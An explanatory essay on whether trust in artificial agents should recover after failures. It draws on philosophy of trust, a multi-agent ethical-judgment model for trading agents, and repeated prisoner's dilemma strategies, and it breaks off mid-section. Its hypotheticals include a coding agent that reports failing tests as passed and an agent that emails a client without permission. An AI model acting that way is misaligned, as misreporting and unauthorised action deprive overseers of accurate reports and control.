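# Should trust in artificial agents be forgiving or intransigent after past failures?

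## What forgiving an artificial agent can mean

Artificial agents are software or robots that choose their own actions to pursue goals someone has given them. They write and merge code, trade with one another, carry passengers and help doctors read scans. All of them fail at times. The party relying on an agent (the trustor) must then decide whether the agent (the trustee) can regain trust through later good conduct, and how much good conduct that should take.

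Suppose a company lets a coding agent merge changes into its software without review. Over eleven months the agent merges two thousand changes without trouble, and then it merges one that deletes part of a customer database. An engineer who looked only at the agent's success rate, which is still above 99.9 percent, would leave the arrangement alone. Another engineer, looking at the lost records, might switch the agent off that afternoon. Neither is obviously foolish. They may disagree about how likely a second failure is or how much damage it would do, and they may also mean different things by trust.

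### Trust, dependence and reliance

Trust can be a belief, a decision or an attitude, and deleting the records may change one without changing the others.

As a belief, trust is an estimate of how the agent will behave at some task. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) define a machine's trust in a human teammate this way, as a belief that the teammate can do the task and a belief that the teammate will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that people seldom trust anyone completely and usually trust them to do particular things. The engineer can therefore lose confidence in the agent's database work and still trust it with documentation.

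Deciding to depend on an agent is a further step after believing in it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes delegation as a transfer of decision authority, and notes that people are more likely to rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The same belief about an agent can therefore lead to different decisions. A team with nobody free to review code may keep an agent that a better-staffed team would drop. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a worker who thinks an agent is highly accurate but still keeps the task because the stakes are high or the work is personally meaningful. How often people use an agent after a failure is therefore a poor measure of whether they still believe in it.

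Unlike the belief or the decision, the attitude involves holding the other party answerable. The philosopher Annette Baier held that trust can end in betrayal, whereas mere reliance can end only in disappointment. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, repeats Katherine Hawley's illustration. A friend who carelessly breaks a vase left in their care owes an apology, but a shelf that collapses under the vase owes nothing, and it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. Reliance, in this sense, is acting on the expectation that something will work, without holding it answerable if it does not. People can rely on something without being certain of it, since they can plan around a supposition they doubt. Engineers often use "reliance" more loosely, for any behaviour that follows from trust, but the narrow sense identifies the cases in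 which there is nobody to forgive.

Most of the philosophers Donati surveys think an artificial agent, such as the coding agent, is more like the shelf than the friend. Mark Ryan would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", and Fabio Fossa argues that an agent whose purposes all come from its designers cannot betray anyone. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp disagree, because they define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet the obligations that come with a thing's function, which requires no human psychology. Donati places artificial agents somewhere between people and objects, largely because their decisions can kill people. That argument is weaker than it seems, since a bridge can also kill people and is still an object. Donati's better argument is that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses a situation before it acts, so its users rely on it to choose well as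 well as to function. Without settling this dispute, a trustor can still form a belief about an agent, decide whether to depend on it, and hold the company that built it answerable.

### Why the agent failed

A competence failure results from a lack of ability or information, while an integrity failure is a breach of a moral rule, a promise or a duty of honesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) studied this distinction in human relationships in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, and *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) applies it to chatbots.

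If nobody had told the coding agent that the database was in live use, its failure was one of competence. If the tests failed and the agent reported that they had passed, its failure was one of integrity. The damage is the same in both cases, but the false report gives the company more reason to distrust the agent. Able agents sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake after two thousand good merges is weak evidence of inability. A false report can also cast doubt on those earlier merges, because the company may have relied on the agent's own reports to judge them good.

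A response can restore trust without giving people good reason to trust again. In two studies, Kim and colleagues found that apologizing repaired trust better than denying culpability after a competence violation, while denial worked better after an integrity violation. But a guilty party can issue a denial as easily as an innocent one. There can be better reasons to restore trust in an agent's competence, since the most effective repair, according to *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, is to demonstrate an ability to find and fix the problem. With software, the demonstration can be literal, because every copy of the coding agent shares the fault and one patch can remove it from all of them.

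The two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart than to define. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), when an agent acts instead of advising, its user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. An agent that emails a client without permission may have misread its instructions or disregarded them, and the user, who sees only the email, may not be able to tell which.

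Researchers studying machines that must decide whether to trust people have met the same difficulty. In *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022) proposed that a machine could infer a person's integrity from observable signs, such as how often the person gave up a task. In their 2024 experiment, 54 people collected products in a simulated supermarket alongside simple artificial agents. Signs of ability, benevolence and integrity affected trustworthiness, but the participants' playing strategy and how they weighed benefits and drawbacks mattered most. A teammate who drops a task may be able and honest but busy with something more rewarding, and a machine that attributes every failure to incompetence or bad faith will misjudge such cases.

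### Two senses of forgiveness

In moral philosophy, forgiveness is a response to wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes several competing views of it. On one common view, the person who forgives gives up resentment but still judges that the act was a culpable wrong. Forgiving therefore differs from excusing, since on most accounts there is nothing to forgive if the wrongdoer could not have known better. Many competence failures would then call for excusing rather than forgiving. It is also doubtful that a machine can be forgiven in this sense, because it may not be the kind of thing that can be blamed.

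Computer scientists and game theorists instead use "forgiveness" to describe a property of an update rule, the procedure by which a trustor changes its trust after each observed action. Under a forgiving rule, later good conduct restores trust within a practical time, while an intransigent rule withholds trust after a failure either permanently or for so long that good conduct cannot restore it in practice. Neither kind of rule involves resentment, and both treat culpable and innocent failures the same way unless the designer makes them distinguish between the two.

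Either kind of forgiveness can occur without the other. A person may forgive a thief and no longer resent him, but still not give him the house keys because the risk seems as high as before. Most philosophers accept that a victim can forgive while refusing to resume the relationship, and some defend this view because it lets a victim forgive a dangerous repeat offender from a safe distance. Conversely, a customer may still resent a bank that cheated her years ago, but move her savings there after reading its recent audits and concluding that its controls now work. Her trust has recovered as both a belief and a decision, although she hasn't forgiven the bank.

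Some philosophers tie forgiveness more closely to renewed trust. Pamela Hieronymi argues that victims forgive when they learn that the past wrong no longer conveys a threat, and much the same evidence would justify trusting the wrongdoer again. Jean Hampton thought that the forgiver comes to see the wrongdoer as a decent person with whom a renewed relationship is possible. Their critics reply that a victim can forgive someone they still consider bad and best avoided. The thief's case supports the critics, since few people would say that a householder who won't give the thief the keys has failed to forgive.

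The two senses also differ on forgetting. On the usual view, a victim who simply forgets a wrong has not forgiven it, but an update rule commonly forgives by giving old evidence less weight until the failure hardly counts. They also differ on who can forgive. Many philosophers hold that only the victim can, while anyone who keeps a score can use a forgiving rule, even if the failure never affected them. Calling a rule forgiving therefore does not imply that it is morally good. A very lenient rule may be closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls condoning, which is failing to resist a wrong strongly enough.

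### What makes a rule forgiving or intransigent

Since Stephen Marsh formalized trust in 1994, computer scientists have written many rules for updating it. Four features largely determine how forgiving a rule is.

| Feature | Forgiving setting | Intransigent setting |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Old failures lose weight as new evidence arrives | Every failure counts in full for ever |
| Weight of a failure | A modest run of good actions offsets it | Only an impracticably long run offsets it |
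| Trust threshold | An agent with a blemished record can reach it | One failure keeps an agent below it |
| Permanent states | None; any score can rise again | A ban that no later conduct lifts |

Memory often takes the form of a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the trustor multiplies old evidence each time new evidence arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a failure loses more than half its weight after seven further observations. With a factor of 0.99, this takes 69 observations. The trust threshold is the score an agent must reach before the trustor will depend on it. A score below the threshold does not necessarily mean distrust, since it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone.

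The features work together, so a rule can be intransigent without any ban. Suppose the company scores its coding agent up to a ceiling of 100, adds one point for each good merge and requires 80 points for unsupervised work. If a failure deducts 50 points, an agent at the ceiling drops to 50 and needs thirty good merges to return to unsupervised work, which takes about five days at its usual pace of about six a day. If a failure deducts 5,000 points, the agent needs 4,980 good merges, which would take more than two years, and the company will probably have replaced it by then.

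Both calculations assume that the agent keeps working. If it merges nothing while its score is below the threshold, it earns no points, and even the mild penalty becomes a permanent ban. A forgiving rule therefore needs a way for a distrusted agent to produce new evidence. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delegated work, which the agent commits without review, from assistive work, which a developer reads before accepting. Moving the agent from delegated to assistive work puts it on probation. Good changes still earn points, and the developer has a chance to catch a bad one before it does harm. This review takes developers' time, and philosophers of trust point out that close monitoring is also a sign of how little trust remains.

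### The two errors

Every rule for updating trust risks trusting an agent that will fail again and shunning one that would have done well. A stricter rule makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Suppose that a hundred agents have each failed once, and that twenty of them would fail again. Barring them all prevents twenty failures but loses eighty good agents. This is better than readmitting them all if one repeated failure does more harm than four good agents do good, which might well be true of a deleted customer database but not of a badly formatted file. To reduce both errors at once, the trustor has to distinguish the twenty from the eighty, either by putting the agents on probation or by investigating why they failed.

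Wrongly readmitting an agent is easier to notice than wrongly barring one. When a readmitted agent fails again, someone writes an incident report, but when a company bars an agent that would have done well, nobody records the good work it would have done. A trustor who learns only from incidents will tighten the rule after each one and never find a reason to loosen it. Philosophers have also paid more attention to misplaced trust than to misplaced distrust, presumably because they think misplaced trust does more harm. Some of the harm of misplaced distrust, such as the dishonour to the person, may disappear when the trustee is a machine, but whatever the agent would have contributed is still lost.

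### Machines, people and institutions as trustors

Pranav V and colleagues divide trustors in software work into individual developers, other agents and organisations. The same division into people, machines and institutions applies well beyond software. The coding agent has all three kinds of trustor: the engineer who assigns its tasks, a second agent that deploys whatever it merges, and the company that owns the database.

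The deploying agent uses a score and a threshold. Its rule contains no resentment, so it can forgive only by letting trust recover, and it will apply a badly chosen penalty as consistently as a good one. The engineer can both let trust recover and give up resentment, and can also refuse to depend on an agent whose score is excellent. The company acts through permissions, contracts and written policy. When it restores an agent's access after an inquiry, the nearest human parallel is an official pardon, which an officeholder can grant without a change of heart. The company also has to justify that decision to customers who lost their records and had no say in it.

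These trustors depend on one another's judgments. Pranav V and colleagues describe a developer who approves a software design and never rereads it line by line. That developer still relies on the agent that produced the design, through the agent that writes the code. A lenient rule in one part of such a chain can undo a strict rule elsewhere. If the deploying agent resumes accepting the coding agent's merges after five days, the company depends on the coding agent again, even if the company's own inquiry has not finished.

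## Trading agents that judge one another's morals

An agent that checks software merges can usually recognise a failure, because the software stops working or data disappear. Moral failures are harder to recognise. Suppose a pension fund lets a software agent manage some of its money on condition that the agent invests responsibly. If that agent works with other trading agents, it has to decide which of their trades were wrong, how many it will tolerate, and whether an agent that has reformed deserves another chance.

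Between 2016 and 2018, Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier developed a model for trading agents that judge one another's morals. Their work was part of ETHICAA, a French project that brought together computer scientists and researchers in the humanities and social sciences. In *Ethics and Autonomous Agents*, Bonnet (2017) describes the project's central problem as regulating systems of people and machines when laws alone do not define the conduct people expect.

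In the model, an agent first judges each action it observes and then combines these judgments into a level of trust. The second step largely determines how forgiving the agent is, though the agent can only forgive actions it judged to be wrong in the first step.

### From values to rightful actions

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate a theory of the good, which classes actions as good or bad, from a theory of the right, which determines what to do. In their example, a starving orphan steals an apple from a supermarket, and the theft may be bad but still acceptable. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI*, point out that this depends on the alternatives, since stealing the apple would no longer be right if the orphan could get it honestly.

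A software agent applies the two theories in order. It first uses its beliefs and desires to work out which actions are possible and which it wants to take. It then consults its moral values and moral rules. Each value has a description of the acts that support it, such as giving to a poor agent for generosity. A moral rule attaches a grade, such as moral, amoral or immoral, to an act or a value in a given situation. One sample rule grades being honest with a liar as "quite good".

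The agent now has three lists, of possible, desired and moral actions, which may differ, and it uses ethical principles to reconcile them. A strict principle might allow only actions that are possible, desired and moral, while a looser one allows any possible and desired action that is not immoral. The agent ranks its principles and compares actions on the highest one first, turning to the next only to break a tie. The actions that come out best are called rightful.

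*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy world in which agents can steal, give, tax or court. Under Robin Hood's rules, stealing from the poor or taxing them is immoral, and giving to them is moral. He wants to give to the poor and to court Marian. His only principle is the demanding one. If he can either give money to a poor peasant or court Marian, the gift is the rightful action, because courtship isn't classed as moral under any of his rules.

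Boissier and colleagues add that courting Marian would become ethical if no gift were possible. Robin's single principle, as they state it, does not allow this, because courtship would still not be moral by any of his rules. He would also need the looser principle, ranked below the demanding one. This small example shows how easily a designer can write rules that produce a different verdict from the one they expected.

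### How much the judge knows

An agent judges another by running the same procedure on the other agent's situation and checking whether the observed action is among the rightful ones. The verdict depends on whose beliefs and rules the judge uses. A blind judgment uses only the judge's own. A partly informed judgment replaces some of them with those of the judged agent, and a fully informed judgment replaces them all.

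In the project's example, Robin Hood learns that Little John has given money to Peter. Giving to Peter is not on Robin's own list of rightful actions, so his blind judgment is that Little John acted unethically. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and that Paul is rich. When Robin substitutes these beliefs for his own, he finds the gift ethical. If he also had Little John's desires, rules and principles, he could reproduce the whole decision. If Little John was wrong about Peter, his failure was one of competence, and Robin mistook it for a moral failure in his blind judgment.

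A judge with partial information may know the other agent's moral rules instead of the facts, much as a patient can assess a doctor against a medical code that does not bind the patient. Or the judge may know the other agent's ethical principles and see how that agent reconciles duty with desire.

More information does not always make a judgment more useful, because the three kinds of judgment test different things. A blind judgment tests whether the other agent did what the judge would have done. A fully informed judgment tests whether the agent followed its own ethics, so a trading agent whose rules permit fraud would pass even when it defrauded someone. The best choice for the pension fund is probably to combine the other agent's beliefs with the fund's own moral rules. This would excuse honest factual mistakes but not bad standards. It would also excuse an agent that never checked its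 facts, unless the fund's rules treated carelessness as wrong in itself.

The judge can ask the other agent for this information, but an agent that has cheated has a reason to misreport what it believed at the time. Boissier and colleagues assume that agents cannot always communicate, so they base the representation of another agent's ethics on observed behaviour.

### From verdicts to trust

A single verdict covers one action at one time. Over a longer period, the judge sorts the other agent's actions into those that conform to the ethics it is applying and those that do not. It then calculates an image:

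**image = summed weight of conforming actions ÷ summed weight of all judged actions**

The weight of an action can depend on how long ago it happened, how serious its consequences were, or some other criterion. The resulting image of the agent always lies between 0 and 1, and the judge labels it improper, neutral or congruent. In Boissier and colleagues' example, an image of 0.75 or more is congruent, so the agent counts as ethical. The judge can then believe that it can trust that agent.

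This works much like a statistical reputation score, except that the judge counts moral verdicts instead of satisfactory transactions. The judge can also keep several moral images of the same agent, one for each set of rules. The pension fund's agent might trust a broker's honesty while distrusting its environmental record.

The judging agent's beliefs about trust also affect its own conduct. Under its rules, for example, it may be irresponsible to delegate a task to an agent known for unethical behaviour, or immoral to be dishonest towards an agent it trusts to be honest. An agent that loses trust may therefore lose work and, under the second rule, a protection against being lied to.

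### Ten actions, two of them wrong

The weights strongly affect how forgiving the formula is. Suppose an agent has ten judged actions, eight right and two wrong, and the judge's trust threshold is 0.75.

| Weighting | Image | Further right actions needed to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| All actions weigh the same | 0.80 | None |
| Weights halve with each step into the past, and the wrongs are the two oldest actions | 0.997 | None |
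| Weights halve with each step into the past, and the wrongs are the two newest actions | 0.25 | 2 |
| Each wrong weighs ten times as much as a right action | 0.29 | 52 |

The first figure is 8 divided by 10. The halving weights can be written as 1 for the oldest action, 2 for the next, and so on up to 512 for the newest, for a total of 1,023. If the two oldest actions are the wrongs, they weigh 3 together, so the image is 1,020/1,023, or about 0.997. If the two newest are the wrongs, they weigh 768, so the image is 255/1,023, or about 0.25. In the last row, the eight right actions weigh 8 and the two wrongs weigh 20, so the image is 8/28. To reach 0.75, the agent needs 60 right actions in total, 52 more than it has, because 60/(60 + 20) is 0.75.

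Under recency weighting, agents therefore forgive old wrongs and punish recent ones. They also discount old good conduct, so a long good record counts for very little. If the judged agent had performed ten thousand right actions before its two recent wrongs, its image would still be about 0.25.

Halving is an extreme choice, equivalent to a forgetting factor of 0.5, and an agent could exploit it. If a trader does wrong at every third action, its image drops to about 0.43 after each wrong, but the next two right actions raise it to about 0.86, so the judge trusts it again before the next wrong. If the judge weighted all actions equally, the trader's image would settle near 0.67 and the judge would stop trusting it.

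Equal weights have the opposite weakness, because a long good record protects an agent that starts behaving badly. The coding agent with two thousand good merges could make 666 harmful ones in a row before its image fell below 0.75. A designer could reduce this risk by weighting actions by their consequences. If deleting customer records weighed a thousand times as much as a good merge, a single deletion would lower the agent's image to 0.67, and it would need a thousand more good merges to return to 0.75.

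However heavily the judge weighs a wrong, a long enough run of right actions will bring the image back above 0.75, so a permanent ban has to come from another part of the model. The designer could set the threshold at 1, which the image can never reach again after a single wrong, or write the ban into the function that turns images into trust. Boissier and colleagues leave that function unspecified. The sample code in their report makes an agent begin to trust another once the image is high enough, but it does not show how the agent stops trusting it.

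### Tolerance and forgiveness as values

Weights and thresholds in this model can have a moral meaning as well as a technical one, because judging another agent and deciding to trust it are actions, and an agent can apply its moral rules to its own actions. Boissier and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent might consider it bad to judge another without enough observations.

They treat tolerance and forgiveness as two values that an agent can hold. An agent's moral threshold is the lowest grade at which it counts an action as conforming. A tolerant agent keeps this threshold low until it has observed enough of the other's conduct, then raises it. If a newcomer's first four trades are one moral and three amoral, a judge that requires moral actions will give it an image of 0.25, while a tolerant judge that accepts amoral actions will give it 1.

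A forgiving agent gives high weight to the most recent observations, which affects how long a wrong matters. Tolerance is different because it affects which actions count as wrong. The pension fund could well want forgiveness without tolerance, holding newcomers to its full standard from their first trade while giving old offences less weight over time.

This is a narrow notion of forgiveness. A person can forgive a wrong immediately, but an agent with this setting gives a fresh wrong more weight than anything else. The setting also involves no emotions. Cointe and colleagues leave them out of the model so that people can check afterwards whether an agent's reasoning conformed to its ethics.

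Because these are values, an agent can judge others by them. Boissier and colleagues give the sample rule "It is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness", for which they cite the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh. An agent with this rule could judge an unforgiving agent immoral and refuse to cooperate with it. If most agents in a market held the rule, unforgiving agents would lose many potential trading partners. The rule could also protect persistent cheats, since an agent that rightly refused to deal with one might damage its own reputation.

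Forgiveness may also weaken the rule against irresponsible delegation. That rule forbids handing tasks to agents known for unethical behaviour, but the judge's weights determine which agents it regards as unethical. A very forgiving judge could delegate to a recent offender after two good trades without breaking the rule. A designer who wants both forgiveness and responsible delegation has to decide how much good conduct makes delegation responsible again, and should probably require more when the task could do serious harm.

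*Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, a conference presentation from the project (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), lists indulgence, intransigence and loyalty among the values that an ethics of trust might describe. Neither it nor the 2018 report defines intransigence, though the report defines tolerance and forgiveness. By analogy with those two, an intransigent agent would apply a high moral threshold from the first observation and keep every wrong at full weight, and it might judge more lenient agents to be lax.

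The ETHICAA project's white paper, *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), explains that agents can calculate trust from their judgments but does not discuss whether that trust should be forgiving. The closest passage, on predictive justice, argues that treating people as guilty because they fit an offender's profile would prevent them from mending their ways. This argument concerns people who have not yet offended, so it doesn't show that a proven offender deserves renewed trust. But it does suggest one drawback of an intransigent rule, which is that an agent that has changed has no way to show it.

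### What the simulated market tested

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier tested the model on a simulated stock market with six assets and randomly assigned starting portfolios. Some agents placed random orders to imitate the noise of a real market. Others speculated on price trends but first checked each trade against their ethics. These ethical agents had information on, for example, which company ran nuclear power plants and which held a label from the Forest Stewardship Council. Their rules classed trading the labelled company's shares as moral, and trading the nuclear company's shares as both moral and immoral, so they needed their ethical principles to resolve the conflict.

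Whenever a trade went through, the ethical agents received a message and updated their images of the agents involved, giving all actions the same weight. An image below 0.4 counted as improper and one of 0.6 or more as congruent, so an agent that did wrong in four of its ten actions would have counted as congruent. The 0.6 threshold is much more lenient than the 0.75 used in the earlier illustration.

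Boissier and colleagues report how one agent's images of the others developed in a simulation with the random traders and three groups of ethical agents, each group with a different theory of the good. Agents with the same ethics kept similar images, and most other images slowly converged on a level that reflected the agent's behaviour. This is reasonable evidence that the formula can distinguish agents with different but stable standards.

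The simulation provides no evidence about forgiveness. It gave equal weight to wrongs in the first minute and the last, so it never used the setting that Boissier and colleagues call forgiving. They report no agent that behaved badly and then reformed, the case in which a forgiving and an intransigent judge would differ most. They also tracked the images but not the profits or losses of agents that acted on them. The 2017 presentation left other ways of combining verdicts to future work. Cointe's (2017) doctoral thesis on the model, *Jugement éthique pour la décision et la coopération dans les systèmes multi-agents*, also used ethical asset management for its experiments, which examined how judgment influenced agents' behaviour and how good the resulting images were.

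Some random traders had to stay active in particular assets, and their images remained at exactly 0 or exactly 1 because the judge regarded everything they could do as wrong or everything as right. A trader stuck at 0 has no conforming actions, so its image will be 0 whatever weights the judge uses. Forgiveness therefore cannot restore trust in an agent that has no opportunity to act well. Whoever assigned the trader to those assets would have to fix the problem.

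In the market, a bad verdict lowers the judge's trust in the other agent, but the other agent learns nothing from it. Cointe and colleagues proposed to change this by defining shame and giving it a role in an agent's decisions. A later thesis that Boissier co-supervised, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022), took a related approach, using symbolic judgments to guide agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). If an agent can learn from a verdict, the judge has an alternative to shunning it and a reason to expect better conduct next time.

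### Mistaken verdicts and chosen weights

A judge can misread a situation if it doesn't account for what the other agent intends to do next. Boissier and colleagues imagine that Little John has just become rich by robbing a rich man. Robin should not immediately treat him as rich, because Little John's ethics will lead him to give the money away. Similarly, a trading agent that sees another buy shares in a polluting company may not know that the buyer intends to vote for cleaner production.

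Judges who know the circumstances can avoid some of these errors, and they can correct others when they learn more. If Robin discovers that Peter was poor after all, he can change his verdict on Little John's gift, and Little John's image will rise although he has done nothing new. Robin would be excusing Little John rather than forgiving him. To make such corrections, a judge needs a record of actions and their circumstances. The agents in the simulated market kept only running totals, which take less memory but are harder to correct.

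The model also ignores intentions, so a deliberate deception and an honest mistake receive the same verdict if the actions look the same. ETHICAA's white paper does distinguish responsibility from guilt. A pupil who gives a wrong answer is responsible for the mistake but not guilty, whereas a drunk driver who kills someone is both. Designers could give integrity failures more weight than competence failures, but the judge would first have to tell them apart. Knowing the other agent's beliefs would help, because a wrong action that would have been right if those beliefs were true was probably a mistake.

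An agent can also mistake a difference in ethics for wrongdoing. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that a judge cannot tell from a negative verdict alone whether it stems from the two agents' principles, their moral rules or their reading of the situation. A judge with enough information could look for the cause by substituting the other agent's beliefs, rules and principles one at a time and noting which substitution changes the verdict. Observation alone may not reveal the difference. For example, Friar Tuck thinks all stealing is immoral, while Little John condemns only stealing from the poor. If Little John checks only whether Tuck steals from the poor, he will find that Tuck never does and will not learn that Tuck's rule is broader.

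Some trustors may have good reason to avoid an agent whose ethics differ from theirs, even if it has done nothing wrong by its own standards. An environmental fund, for example, need not let an honest oil investor manage its money. The investor cannot restore trust by following its own ethics, because the more faithfully it does so, the worse its image with the fund becomes. It would have to adopt the fund's standards, at least when working for the fund. The fund is declining to cooperate because of a disagreement, not punishing a failure, so it would be wrong to call it unforgiving.

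Trust can fall even when the judging agent has observed no new action. In another of the project's examples, the Sheriff of Nottingham revises his judgment of Friar Tuck after seeing him join the Merry Men, Robin's band. Membership may be useful evidence about what Tuck will do next. But if membership directly lowers the Sheriff's image of Tuck, right actions may not be enough to raise it again, and the Sheriff should also be ready to revise his judgment if Tuck leaves.

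The hardest problem is that the designer chooses the weights. If an agent's last two actions out of ten were wrong, it is trustworthy when all actions count equally but untrustworthy when each action counts half as much as the one after it, and its conduct doesn't show which weighting is correct. ETHICAA's white paper warns against this kind of calculation, listing numerical measures of conformity to a moral value and numerical thresholds among the temptations of programming ethics. It argues that if the numbers have no basis in fact, the only justification left for a decision is that it scored best.

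Counting every action equally is also a way of weighting them, so removing the weights would still leave a choice about how much each action counts. An explicit formula at least lets the fund's managers see that choice and dispute it. Agents that treat forgiveness as a value can dispute it too, although they do so under rules that a designer also wrote.

Some weights can be based on evidence. If the fund's records showed that traders who had cheated and then made fifty honest trades were no more likely to cheat than anyone else, the fund would have good reason to give the old offence little or no weight by then. It could weight a serious wrong by the loss it caused. But the fund would still have to decide how much risk of another fraud to accept in return for a useful trading partner, which it couldn't determine from past trades alone.

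## Repeated games in which partners make mistakes

A trader that knows how the pension fund's agent weighs old offences can plan around those weights. If two honest trades restore the trust lost through a fraud, the trader loses little by committing one. If no number of honest trades can restore it, the trader has good reason to stay honest, but a single mistyped order may end a partnership that suited both sides. The agent's rule for updating trust therefore affects what a partner does next, as well as how the agent judges its past conduct. Game theorists have studied this effect for decades with a model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

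In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs appear in a review by Brembs (1996), *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (the reward, R) | 0 (the sucker's payoff, S) |
| **Player defects** | 5 (the temptation, T) | 1 (the punishment, P) |

In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting whatever its partner does, so two self-interested players each end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Repetition can change this, because a player that defects in one round may lose its partner's cooperation in later rounds. How much it loses depends on the rule its partner follows.

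Four rules have received most of the attention. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Generous tit for tat does the same, except that it has a fixed probability of cooperating after the partner defects. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. Grim trigger is intransigent, and the other three are forgiving.

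### What one accidental defection does

Without mistakes, any two players who share one of these rules cooperate forever and earn 3 a round. Now suppose each player has a 1 percent chance in every round of doing the opposite of what it intended.

If two grim-trigger players each make an error with probability 0.01 per round, they get through fifty rounds without an error with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. The first error arrives after about fifty rounds on average, and from then on both players defect.

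Tit for tat fails more slowly. If one player defects by accident, its partner defects in the next round, while the first player copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each earns 5 and 0 alternately, for an average of 2.5. A second error may restore mutual cooperation, or it may leave both players defecting until another error occurs. Over a long game the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves, so each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25.

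Making errors rarer does not raise this long-run average. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula in which the long-run payoff depends only on the ratio of mistaken defections to mistaken acts of cooperation. If the two are equally common, the payoff is 2.25 whether errors happen once in a hundred moves or once in a million. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically worsen tit for tat's performance. Rarer errors do postpone the damage. With a 1 percent error rate, two tit-for-tat players still expect about 2.58 in the fiftieth round, compared with about 1.76 for two grim-trigger players.

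The other two rules recover quickly. When a player using win-stay lose-shift defects by accident, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the error. With generous tit for tat, the exchange of punishments ends as soon as one player, by chance, doesn't retaliate against a defection.

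| Rule | Long-run average for two players who share it, with 1% errors | Long-run average for a partner that always defects, without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one defection in three | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 3 |

The right-hand column shows the drawback of this resilience. A persistent defector earns nothing extra against the two stricter rules but does well against the more forgiving ones. Against win-stay lose-shift, it alternately earns 5 and 1, which averages exactly what it would have earned by cooperating, so with these payoffs the rule barely deters steady defection.

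Work with simulated and human players supports the arithmetic about tit for tat. In a computer tournament with noise run by Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), tit for tat performed rather poorly, and rules that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that accidental errors made people less cooperative when their partner followed strict tit for tat. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), forgiveness also helps to stabilise cooperation when players take turns and some are exploiters.

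### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit for tat needs a number: the probability, q, of cooperating after the partner has defected. If q is too low, the rule behaves like tit for tat and errors echo for a long time. If it is too high, a partner can profit by defecting on purpose. The highest safe value is

**q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)]**

Each term blocks one way of exploiting a generous player. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R, or 2, in the round when it defects. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, in which case the partner gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − q), which exceeds the gain of 2 only if q is below one third.

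A partner that defects in every round earns 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4q. This is less than the 3 available from cooperation as long as q is below one half. The generous player has to guard against both tactics, so the lower limit of one third applies.

Above that limit, a partner gains by defecting occasionally. If q is 0.5, a partner who defects once gains 2 and then loses only 1.5 on average. If q is 0.9, a partner who always defects averages 4.6 a round, while the generous player averages 0.1.

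The limit of one third also assumes that the game never ends. If there is only a 90 percent chance of another round after each one, the game may end before the trustor retaliates, and the safe limit drops to about 0.26. A trustor's safe limit on forgiveness is lower near the end of a contract than at the beginning.

Molander found this limit, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached it again in 1992 with a simulation that Brembs describes. They started with 99 randomly chosen rules and one close to tit for tat, and let the more successful rules spread. Rules that almost always defected spread first, by exploiting the most forgiving ones. When the forgiving rules had gone, the defectors mostly met one another and earned little, and the near-tit-for-tat rule took over. Once this stricter rule had cleared out the defectors, it gave way to a rule very close to generous tit for tat with a q of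 one third.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves later proved a similar result for a population whose players follow one of three rules: constant defection, near-tit-for-tat or a generous rule. If q is below the limit, then from some starting mixtures the generous players displace everyone else. With payoffs like those above and q somewhat over the limit, the defectors can still die out, but the generous players then share the population with the stricter ones. A lenient trustor may depend on stricter trustors to keep exploiters rare.

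### The case for grim trigger

Grim trigger is the largest threat available in this game, since a player can always secure at least 1 a round by defecting. A player who defects against tit for tat gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. A player who defects against grim trigger gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round.

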